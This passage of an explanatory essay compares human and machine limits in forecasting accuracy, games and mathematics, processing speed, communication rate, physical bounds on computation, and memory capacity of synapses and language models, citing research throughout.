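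But much of the gap to 100 may be impossible for anyone to close. Harford's description fits the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For the biased coin, the best forecast is a 70% chance of heads on every toss, which gives B = 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 and a score of 54. On a test made up of such coins, a perfect reasoner would score only 4 points more than someone who knew nothing and always answered 50%.

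Nobody knows the highest possible score on real political questions, so Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that we can only compare forecasters with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) made such a comparison, but it has two weaknesses. Harford notes that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different, later ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that forecasters can see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had demonstrably beaten that price. Anyone who copied it would have scored close to the best forecasters, so similar scores on these questions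 are weak evidence of similar skill.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which people and AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions. In early 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of ten bots on 99 questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, to avoid picking those that were merely lucky on these 99, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for the following season and all the earlier ones.

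| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The summer gap is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. People still had a small lead as individuals, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot in the summer, compared with nine of the ten in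 the spring.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI. In the summer cup a year earlier, Metaculus's own bot came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, warns that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to play down the bots' success.

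The results have not yet refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting, especially teams, although *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists it among those that events have refuted or soon will. The team of professionals has not lost a season, and many of the questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, had nothing to do with geopolitics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the claim of parity and reports that AI has not matched superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients. But Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and it admits that its sample is small.

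### A shared ceiling or a moment of overtaking

Even if the prediction holds, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for it could be wrong. We would expect a tie if both teams had reached the irreducible error, but also if the bots were still improving and had just drawn level with people on their way past them. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only 1 point by the summer. That could be the start of a plateau, but the spring score alone was uncertain by about 3.6 points in either direction.

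The teams' disagreements are some evidence that at least one team was below the limit. A forecaster at the limit gives each event the correct probability for the available information, so two forecasters at the limit would agree on every question. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the teams clearly gave different probabilities.

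When two teams are equally accurate but make different forecasts, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either team's. Suppose the professionals give an event a 60% chance and the bots give it 80%. If it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the teams' average is 0.50 and the 70% forecast's error is 0.49. The combined forecast is better by 0.01 either way, so neither team can have reached the limit set by the available information.

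The teams could still have been near the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Metaculus's uncertainty range for the spring suggests that the teams' scores on a single question typically differed by about 18 points, which implies that averaging the two forecasts would have gained only about 0.4 points per question at most. But averaging can't remove mistakes that both teams make, and those could be much larger.

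If the bots start to beat the professionals by a clear margin, season after season, the tie was the point at which they were overtaking them. To detect a lead of about 1 point, Metaculus would need roughly 1,300 questions instead of 99, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. The questions should also be about politics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, and their accuracy will become clear as the events are decided.

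A gap between people and bots that stays near zero would be harder to interpret. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI for research, so people and bots could keep improving together. To check for this, we would have to compare new bots with old ones on the same questions. If much more capable AI models stopped producing better forecasts, and people did no better either, a shared ceiling would be the most likely explanation.

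The bots seem to have room to improve. De Neufville points out that they can't read some web pages that people can, a problem that programmers should be able to fix. He adds that an AI model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that experts told him AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If so, the bots have not reached the limit on such questions.

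Forecasts about AI itself seem to contain avoidable errors by both people and machines. Alexander says that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. One such surprise proves little by itself, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. An error that keeps going in the same direction is reducible, however, because a forecaster who notices it can correct for it.

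### Chess, Go and mathematics

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and the rules involve no chance. The games therefore have no irreducible error like that in predicting a coin flip, and every losing move is avoidable in principle. Before strong programs existed, nobody could be sure how many losing moves the best players were making.

Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, reached a peak rating of 2882. The program Stockfish is rated roughly 3600 on lists compiled from games between programs. These lists are only loosely tied to human ratings, but if the gap is about 700 points, Carlsen could expect to score less than 2% of the points against Stockfish, or about one draw in 30 games. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and add that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that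 plays much better than he does.

Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play, because chess, unlike checkers, has not been solved. The best programs now draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers often start them from unbalanced positions to get more wins. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player would have few chances to beat these programs. If it won 5% of its games against the best current program and drew the rest, its rating would be only about 17 points higher. Chess programs may therefore be close to the highest rating possible in games against each other, but that rating is hundreds of points above any person's.

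In Go, human play was further below the limit than programs' first victories over top players suggested, even though people had studied the game for more than two thousand years. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, by four games to one in 2016. The next year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none, which showed that the earlier program was also far from the limit.

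Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that games are exceptions because the players have all the information they need. That is a fair point about elections. But mathematics, too, gives people all the information they need, and it is far more useful than chess. The axioms settle whether a proof is valid, and a mathematician who fails to find one is missing an idea or enough time to search. (Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, but that limit applies equally to people and machines.)

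In 2026 AI found several answers that mathematicians had missed for decades. One is a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Noahpinion describes another, the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed that had been open for 87 years. Solving it required no new measurements, so a better search could have found the answer at any time. Mathematicians were evidently well short of the limit on these problems, even though some had worked on little else for years.

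OpenAI's October results, most of them from a single prompt, are better evidence of an advantage for machines over people than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report in The Verge that a separate proof of a more general version, produced by people without AI, appeared on the same day as the Claude proof. If that separate proof is correct, unaided mathematicians could reach the result too, though it took them 167 years.

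## Speed and communication rate: neurons, chips and the speed of light

Mathematicians might find many of the proofs that AI finds if they had enough decades, but most tasks have a deadline. A machine that takes the same steps as a person a million times faster can outperform that person even if it reasons no better.

### Neurons and transistors

A neuron sends signals as spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called an axon. According to Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient*, the highest firing rate is about 1,000 spikes per second. The fastest synapses, the junctions between neurons, transmit a signal in about a millisecond.

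Most neurons are much slower. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* (2026) describes tests on slices of cortex that surgeons removed from young epilepsy patients. Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, kept up with 20 electrical pulses per second but not with 50 or 100. Fast-spiking interneurons, a rarer type, kept up with 100. Average rates are lower still. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell assumes a typical synapse is active about once every two seconds.

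Computer chips run at about a billion clock cycles per second, and a transistor can switch once per cycle. Cannell therefore estimates that chips are about a million times faster than neurons. The figure in Nautilus is 10 million, which implies a computer that performs 10 billion operations per second.

These ratios compare a complicated element with a simple one. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, while a chip needs hundreds or thousands of transistors for a single multiplication. An element's speed shows how quickly a device can take successive steps, but not how much computation it performs in total.

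Physics allows much faster computing elements. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes using the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons. He estimates that each bit could take part in about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a million times the clock rate of a chip.

### How long signals take to arrive

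The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second. In axons with an insulating layer of myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* mentions axons more than 15 micrometres thick in the human spinal cord, but those in the cortex are far thinner. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* gives diameters of 0.1 to 1 micrometre for axons that stay within one area of the cortex, which have no myelin along most of their length. For axons that connect different areas in macaques, it gives about 1 to 3 micrometres.

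Measurements in living people are consistent with this. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, used electrodes in the brains of 17 patients to time signals along four major bundles of axons. Most connections were slow and a few were very fast.

A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres, a little less than the width of a brain. Light covers the same distance in a third of a nanosecond, about 3 million times faster. In a millisecond light travels 300 kilometres, so the two ends of a machine that wide could exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the width to 200 kilometres. If the nerve signal travelled at 10 metres per second, both widths would be ten times as large.

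However, such a machine could not run at full speed as a single unit. Cannell points out that the fastest signals cover about the same distance per step in brains and in computers. The fastest axon signals travel about 10 centimetres in the millisecond between spikes, and a signal in a wire, at roughly half the speed of light, also travels on the order of 10 centimetres in one clock cycle. In a machine 300 kilometres wide with a billion cycles per second, a processor would wait a million cycles for a signal from the far end, so it would have to do most of its work locally.

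### Communication with the outside

People are slowest when telling others what they know. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. In one of their examples, the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possible things. If the guesser usually wins, the first player has selected one of about a million things in a few seconds, which is 20 bits at 10 bits per second or less.

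Typing gives a similar result, about 10 bits per second. A fast typist enters about 10 characters per second, and English text contains only about 1 bit per character because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before.

These examples count only deliberate choices. Someone standing on a moving bus constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and including those adjustments would make the count much higher. The senses also take in far more than 10 bits per second. Cannell estimates that a person receives about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, after compression, in 10 billion steps of a fifth of a second each, or 500,000 bits per second. Ten bits per second is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast people can pass on what they know, but a poor measure of how much the brain processes.

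The New York Times (2024) compares it with the typical American home's internet connection, which downloads about 262 million bits per second. Links between AI chips are much faster. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, announced in 2024, can send 0.9 terabytes (about 7 × 10¹² bits) per second to neighbouring chips while receiving the same amount. At the physical extreme, Lloyd's figures imply that a one-kilogram computer at about 600 million degrees could send out about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second as radiation.

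| | Brain | Current chip | Physical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second by one element | At most about 1,000 | About 10⁹ | About 10¹⁵ in ordinary matter |
| Signal speed | At most about 100 m/s | About 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s | 3 × 10⁸ m/s |
| Delay across 10 cm | At least 1 millisecond | About 0.7 nanoseconds | 0.33 nanoseconds |
| Bits per second sent out | About 10, by deliberate action | About 7 × 10¹², to other chips | About 7 × 10⁴⁰, for Lloyd's one-kilogram computer |

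The chip column somewhat overstates signal speed, since signals travel through long, thin wires on a real chip at less than half the speed of light. Chips are already within a factor of two, or perhaps a few dozen, of the physical limit on signal speed, so nearly all the remaining room for improvement is in the other rows.

### Copying what a machine has learned

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, so copying them to a second machine transfers everything the network has learned. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) points out that people cannot transfer the contents of one brain directly to another. He argues that much of what seems characteristic of human intelligence, including language and teaching, developed to get around this limit. Writing, companies and scientific journals help groups get around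 it. A Go player can learn from games that earlier generations recorded, but only by studying them.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of 8 bits each, or 8 × 10¹² bits in total. A Blackwell link could send them in about a second, and the typical home connection could download them in eight and a half hours. A person dictating them at 10 bits per second would need about 25,000 years. This comparison understates what language can do, because a teacher doesn't have to recite the state of every synapse. She can say "the bridge is closed" and rely on what her listener already knows about bridges. But she can't pass on skills she can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle, while copying a model's weights also copies skills like this.

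Machines can also combine what they learn. If a thousand copies of a driving program each drive for an hour, the developer can train the next version on all thousand hours and install it in every car. A human who drives for an hour learns only from that hour and from what other drivers can explain. Griffiths adds that if an intelligent system could send its experience to another copy before it was destroyed, its destruction might not be such a bad outcome for it.

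A network can be copied to a second machine only if that machine runs the same network design. Otherwise, the developer must train a new network on the old one's outputs. Averaging the forecasts of people and bots helps because they make different errors, but a thousand identical copies with the same information would mostly make the same ones.

### Physical bounds on the number of operations

Quantum mechanics limits a computer's speed according to its energy. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, derives the minimum time an isolated system needs to change into a state that a perfect measurement could always distinguish from the original, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. If the system's average energy is E above its lowest possible energy, the change takes at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A system that passes through a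 long series of different states, rather than switching back and forth between two, needs at least h/2E for each change. Each extra joule therefore adds at most 2/h, or about 3 × 10³³, operations per second.

Lloyd applied the faster of these limits to a one-kilogram computer. Its energy, from E = mc², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform at most 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second. The limit for long series of states gives half as many.

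Hans Bremermann had reached a similar figure decades earlier. A computer can represent information by energy levels, and he used the uncertainty principle to argue that nobody can distinguish levels less than h/t apart in a time t. A machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to divide into such levels, so it can process at most mc²/h bits per second, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram. Bremermann (1962), in *Self-Organizing Systems-1962*, rounded this up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram and called it a conjecture. Lloyd notes that critics said such arguments misinterpret the uncertainty principle, an objection the later theorem avoids.

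These figures for a kilogram assume that the machine can use all its mass as energy for calculation. In a real laptop, nearly all that energy stays in the mass of its particles, and the laptop uses billions of electrons to represent each bit. Lloyd compares the inside of a computer that reached the limit to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with an error rate below one in 10¹⁰ operations, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts to get rid of its errors, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach such limits.

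His less extreme computer, made of ordinary matter, has about 10²⁵ nuclei per kilogram and could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each nucleus performed 10¹⁵. A current chip with 100 billion transistors, half of which switch in each cycle, performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ switching operations per second at a billion cycles per second, some 20 orders of magnitude fewer. Forethought expects better chip technology to yield only about 6 orders of magnitude of improvement. The physical bounds therefore help little in forecasting what engineers will build, but they do show that chips are not yet close to a fundamental limit on operations per second.

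Energy alone may not limit computing speed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a theoretical quantum computer whose state is spread over many consecutive steps of a calculation at once, like a wide wave moving along a line. The computer passes through only about three fully distinguishable states from start to finish, however many steps the calculation has. The theorem still holds, but its usual interpretation fails because the number of distinguishable states no longer equals the number of operations. Longer calculations need more parts, and Jordan concludes that a real speed limit also requires limits on how densely parts can store information and how fast signals can travel.

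Bremermann argued from his bound that hard problems need better methods as well as faster machines, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the bound's exact value. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit for 10 billion years, would process about 3 × 10⁹² bits. He cites an estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves in chess, so even this computer would fall more than 27 orders of magnitude short of checking them all.

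### Does thinking need long chains of steps?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that speed gives machines an advantage beyond finishing sooner. A processor that performs 1,000 sequential operations per second can imitate 1,000 processors that each perform one per second. The slower processors cannot always match the faster one, because each step of a calculation may depend on the result of the step before. Yudkowsky cites a neuroscience rule that anything a brain does on the timescale of perception, such as recognising a face, takes at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel.

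He compares the brain to a spreadsheet program on a computer that runs at only 100 cycles per second. Such a program might need a billion processors to respond in time, but this would not mean that spreadsheets inherently require so much calculation. He therefore considers it obvious that a skilled builder who can use a billion steps in a row could create general intelligence with fewer total operations per second than the brain uses.

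Two simple tasks show when he is right. In the first, a computer squares a number, keeps the last 20 digits, squares those, and so on a billion times, without using a shortcut. A processor that performs a billion steps per second finishes in one second. A machine limited to 100 steps per second takes nearly four months, even with a trillion processors, because each squaring uses the result of the one before. The second task is to add up a billion numbers. The slow machine can add all the pairs at the same time, then add the results in pairs, and finish after 30 rounds, or 0.3 seconds. A single fast processor that adds one number at a time takes one second.

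Nobody knows how much of intelligence resembles the first task. Vision evidently does not need long chains of steps, since the brain sees without them. Long arithmetic and careful planning seem to need more steps.

Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that, in practice, physics allows only parallel computation to be efficient. A chip with 100 billion transistors that ran one instruction at a time would leave nearly all of them idle. Working in parallel, it could perform tens or hundreds of thousands of low-precision calculations per cycle, or perhaps billions if its circuits were more like the brain's. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. A processor that performed these one at a time, at a billion per second, would take about 28 hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

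Distance also limits the speed of a purely serial machine. If each step needs a number from a random place in a memory 10 centimetres wide, the speed of light allows only a few billion steps per second, however fast the transistors are. Lloyd calculated that a bit in his one-kilogram computer could flip about 10 billion times while a signal crossed the machine. Even a computer at the limits of physics would therefore have to do most of its work in parallel, unless it were compressed into a black hole, which would make it fully serial.

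Cannell is right that a purely serial design would be wasteful, but AI chips have thousands of units working in parallel, each running about a million times faster than the fastest neurons. Yudkowsky's argument has also gained some support since Cannell's essay, which noted that the Transformer is shallow, with relatively few layers. Developers now train models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens goes through a million layers in sequence. At 100 steps per second, a brain would need nearly three hours for a million steps, though one layer of a network is not equivalent to one step in the brain.

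### The brain's energy budget

Cannell's second reply concerns why the brain is slow. He calculates that electronic switches could run at around a million cycles per second even at the low voltages neurons use. But energy use rises in proportion to speed. He estimates how much power an artificial brain as energy-efficient as a real one would need at different speeds.

| Maximum steps per second | Speed compared with a brain | Power |
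|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 watts |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10 kilowatts |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 10 megawatts |

With only 10 watts available, a designer must choose between a large memory that works slowly and a small one that works fast. Cannell argues that the large, slow memory is more powerful because a learner has to store what it has experienced. On this view, the brain's slowness is part of a good evolutionary tradeoff.

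This explanation is convincing for an animal that has to find its own food, but an engineer can use more power. Readers of Cannell's essay compared this to flight, where a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries more people. Cannell agreed that energy is not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he thinks it would be for a superintelligence.

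By his own figures, the artificial brain would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours if it ran on ten kilowatts, about what four household ovens use. That much thinking would take about 88 kilowatt-hours at any speed, because a faster machine uses more power for a shorter time. Nobody has yet built hardware this efficient, so a current machine would need considerably more energy.

Heat is a more serious obstacle than total energy use. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized device using 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. A builder could spread the hardware through a hall 100 metres wide to keep it cooler, but light takes a third of a microsecond to cross that distance. Steps involving the whole machine could then happen at most 3 million times per second, which is still 3,000 times the firing rate of the fastest neurons.

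Cannell concludes that an AI on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate. Even if he is right, the limit could be far above human speed, because the artificial brain could be thousands of times faster than a person.

### Why moving data is often the bottleneck

Slow memory limits most real chips long before they reach any of these bounds. On Cannell's figures, a high-end chip has to use each number it reads from memory about 1,000 times to run at full speed.

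Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the standard school method uses every entry 10,000 times. Multiplying one such matrix by a single column of numbers uses each entry of the matrix only once, so the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for data, and faster multipliers would not speed up the calculation.

Shrinking transistors tends to make the problem worse. If engineers shrink every part of a flat chip to a tenth of its width, 100 times as many transistors fit in the same area. But the number of wires that can leave the chip grows at best tenfold, so each transistor's share of the connection to outside memory falls to a tenth or less of what it was.

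Moving data also takes energy. Cannell considers a network the size of the brain, with about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths, running on graphics chips from 2021. Moving each bit about 3 centimetres from memory to the processor takes about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules. Reading all the bits once therefore takes 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this energy use because its synapses both store the connection strengths and do the calculation. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those than connections.

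Memory also limits how fast a single AI can think on current chips. According to Cannell, a high-end chip has 100 gigabytes of memory and can perform about 10¹² reads per second. If a network fills that memory with one-byte parameters and uses all of them at every step, each step takes at least a tenth of a second. Dividing the network among more chips helps because each chip has less to read, but the chips must then spend more time exchanging results.

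On graphics chips, it is much easier to run a thousand copies of a network at roughly human speed than to run one copy a thousand times faster. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 chips just to hold it, and that those chips could then run about 1,000 copies at once, because every copy can use the same parameters each time the chips read them.

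## Storage and precision: synapses, chips and physical bounds

Cannell's figure of 1,000 chips assumes that the synapses in a human brain hold about 10¹⁵ bits. To check this, we need to know how many synapses there are and how precisely the brain can set the strength of each one.

### How much one synapse can store

Most of the synapses that excite a neuron sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the branches where the neuron receives signals. Stronger synapses generally have larger spine heads, so the size of the head reflects the synapse's strength. The more precisely the brain controls this size, the more information it can store. If two synapses that should be equally strong often differed in size by half, head size could store very little information.

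Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, compared pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. In each pair, one axon connected to the same branch of a neuron in two places. Both synapses had received the same signals, so they should be equally strong. The team measured 17 such pairs from three rats, using three-dimensional models built from electron microscope images. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation of spine head volume was 8.3% of the mean. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different branches were no more alike than random pairs.

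Because of this small variation, sizes that are very close together can't represent different values. Bartol and colleagues required an ideal observer to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. Each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one below. The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest, and about 26 steps of 17% cover that range (ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26). A spine head with 26 distinguishable sizes can store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

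Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, repeated the estimate without assuming a threshold. They sorted 288 spine heads into bins as wide as the typical variation within a pair, and found 24 distinguishable sizes, give or take about 5. At the observed frequencies, a synapse holds 4.1 bits, compared with 4.59 if every size were equally common. This agrees with the earlier estimate, but both rely largely on the same block of rat brain, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than independent samples would give. Other synapses may hold less. Samavat et al. (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, found only 10 sizes, or about 3 bits, in another part of the hippocampus, even after stimulation that strengthens synapses.

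*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) gives estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 6.6 × 10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre. At that density, a cortex of roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres would have about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is within Merkle's range. At 4.5 bits each, they would hold about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or nearly 190 terabytes. This agrees with Cannell's figure, but it assumes that synapses throughout the human cortex are as precise as those in a small sample of rat hippocampus.

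The total also assumes an ideal observer who can measure every synapse. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* treats how much it can safely retrieve as a separate question. When synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories overwrite old ones, as Barrett and van Rossum (2008) explain in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*.

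A synapse can store information in its location as well as its strength, because the brain can grow new synapses in different places. If a synapse could have formed on any of 1,000 neurons, its location holds about 10 bits, twice as much as its strength.

### How much people remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated human memory from behaviour instead. (He is not Rolf Landauer, the physicist known for work on the energy cost of computing.) In 1986 he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory helped. To allow for guessing, he often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then converted the difference into bits and divided by study time.

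Merkle reports that people in Landauer's experiments remembered close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Someone awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years has about 1.5 × 10⁹ seconds to learn. At 2 bits per second, that comes to 3 × 10⁹ bits, or less than 400 megabytes. Landauer's own round figure was 10⁹ bits.

Later work supports parts of this. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe a large picture-memory experiment whose result, 13.8 bits per item, falls within Landauer's range of 10 to 14. Their best guess for how much an adult has learned about English is 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms at 300 bits each. Grammar takes fewer than 1,000 bits. These inputs are all rough guesses, but language alone would fill Landauer's 10⁹ bits only if the true total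 were about 80 times higher.

The synapse estimate is about a million times larger than Landauer's, but the two don't contradict each other, because he measured how fast people learn things they can later be tested on, not how much the brain can store. Landauer drew this distinction himself in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Merkle points out that Landauer's tests also missed skills such as riding a bicycle, and synapses have to store everything the brain needs to see, move and understand speech.

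How much storage a machine needs therefore depends on the goal. It needs about 10⁹ bits to match the facts and impressions a person can report, but might need 10¹⁵ to copy the brain synapse by synapse. Matching a person's overall ability could take any amount in between.

### How much a language model can store

Researchers can measure a language model's storage more directly because they control all its training data. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

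Suppose each training sequence has 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token then holds 11 bits, and the sequence holds 704. A model that has partly memorised the sequence gives the correct tokens a higher probability, so a program can use its predictions to compress the sequence. If the compressed version takes 100 bits, the model must hold the other 604. As researchers add more sequences, the total number of bits memorised rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used sequences of exactly this kind and found 3.95 bits per parameter for a small model.

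Facts are more useful than random tokens, but models seem to store somewhat less of them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with details such as birthday, home town, university and employer. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They could also answer questions about the facts, so they had not just memorised sentences.

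Some experiments disagree with these figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter when models had to memorise random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and that storage does not grow in proportion to model size. They searched for the narrowest model that could memorise a given number of random facts, from 45 to 49,920. The required width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, which suggests that a slightly larger model could hold far more facts.

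However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every person, place or thing in the facts. In these experiments the table grew with the number of facts, so it could have stored much of the extra information. In any case, a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits, so a model of fixed size can't store an exponentially growing number of random facts.

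### What this means for a model of fixed size

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. This is thousands of times Landauer's estimate for a person. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model would have room for at least 140 times as much. Real training is less efficient. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters just to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes through it.

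A model of fixed size cannot store everything it is trained on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. When a model fills up, it starts to store less about individual examples and more about patterns that many examples share, which are often more useful than the examples themselves.

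Li tested whether better software lets a model of the same size recall more facts. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited scientists. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about the same amount. Newer models did no better than older ones of equal size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score has halved about every three and a half months. Each extra fact takes up storage, but a model can reason better by using a better method that needs no more memory.

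This is good evidence that factual memory has a ceiling that software has not been raising, though it doesn't prove that every model had filled its memory. Training data also affects how many useful facts a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, models stored a twentieth as many useful facts. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

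The ceiling is still far above human ability. The 80-gigabyte chip discussed earlier holds 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits, over 600 times Landauer's figure for a lifetime of human memory. Programs running on it can also look up facts on a disk instead of keeping them all in the chip's memory.

### How much could physics allow?

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information fits into a region of space. For a sphere of radius R that contains a total energy E, the number of bits I satisfies

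I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

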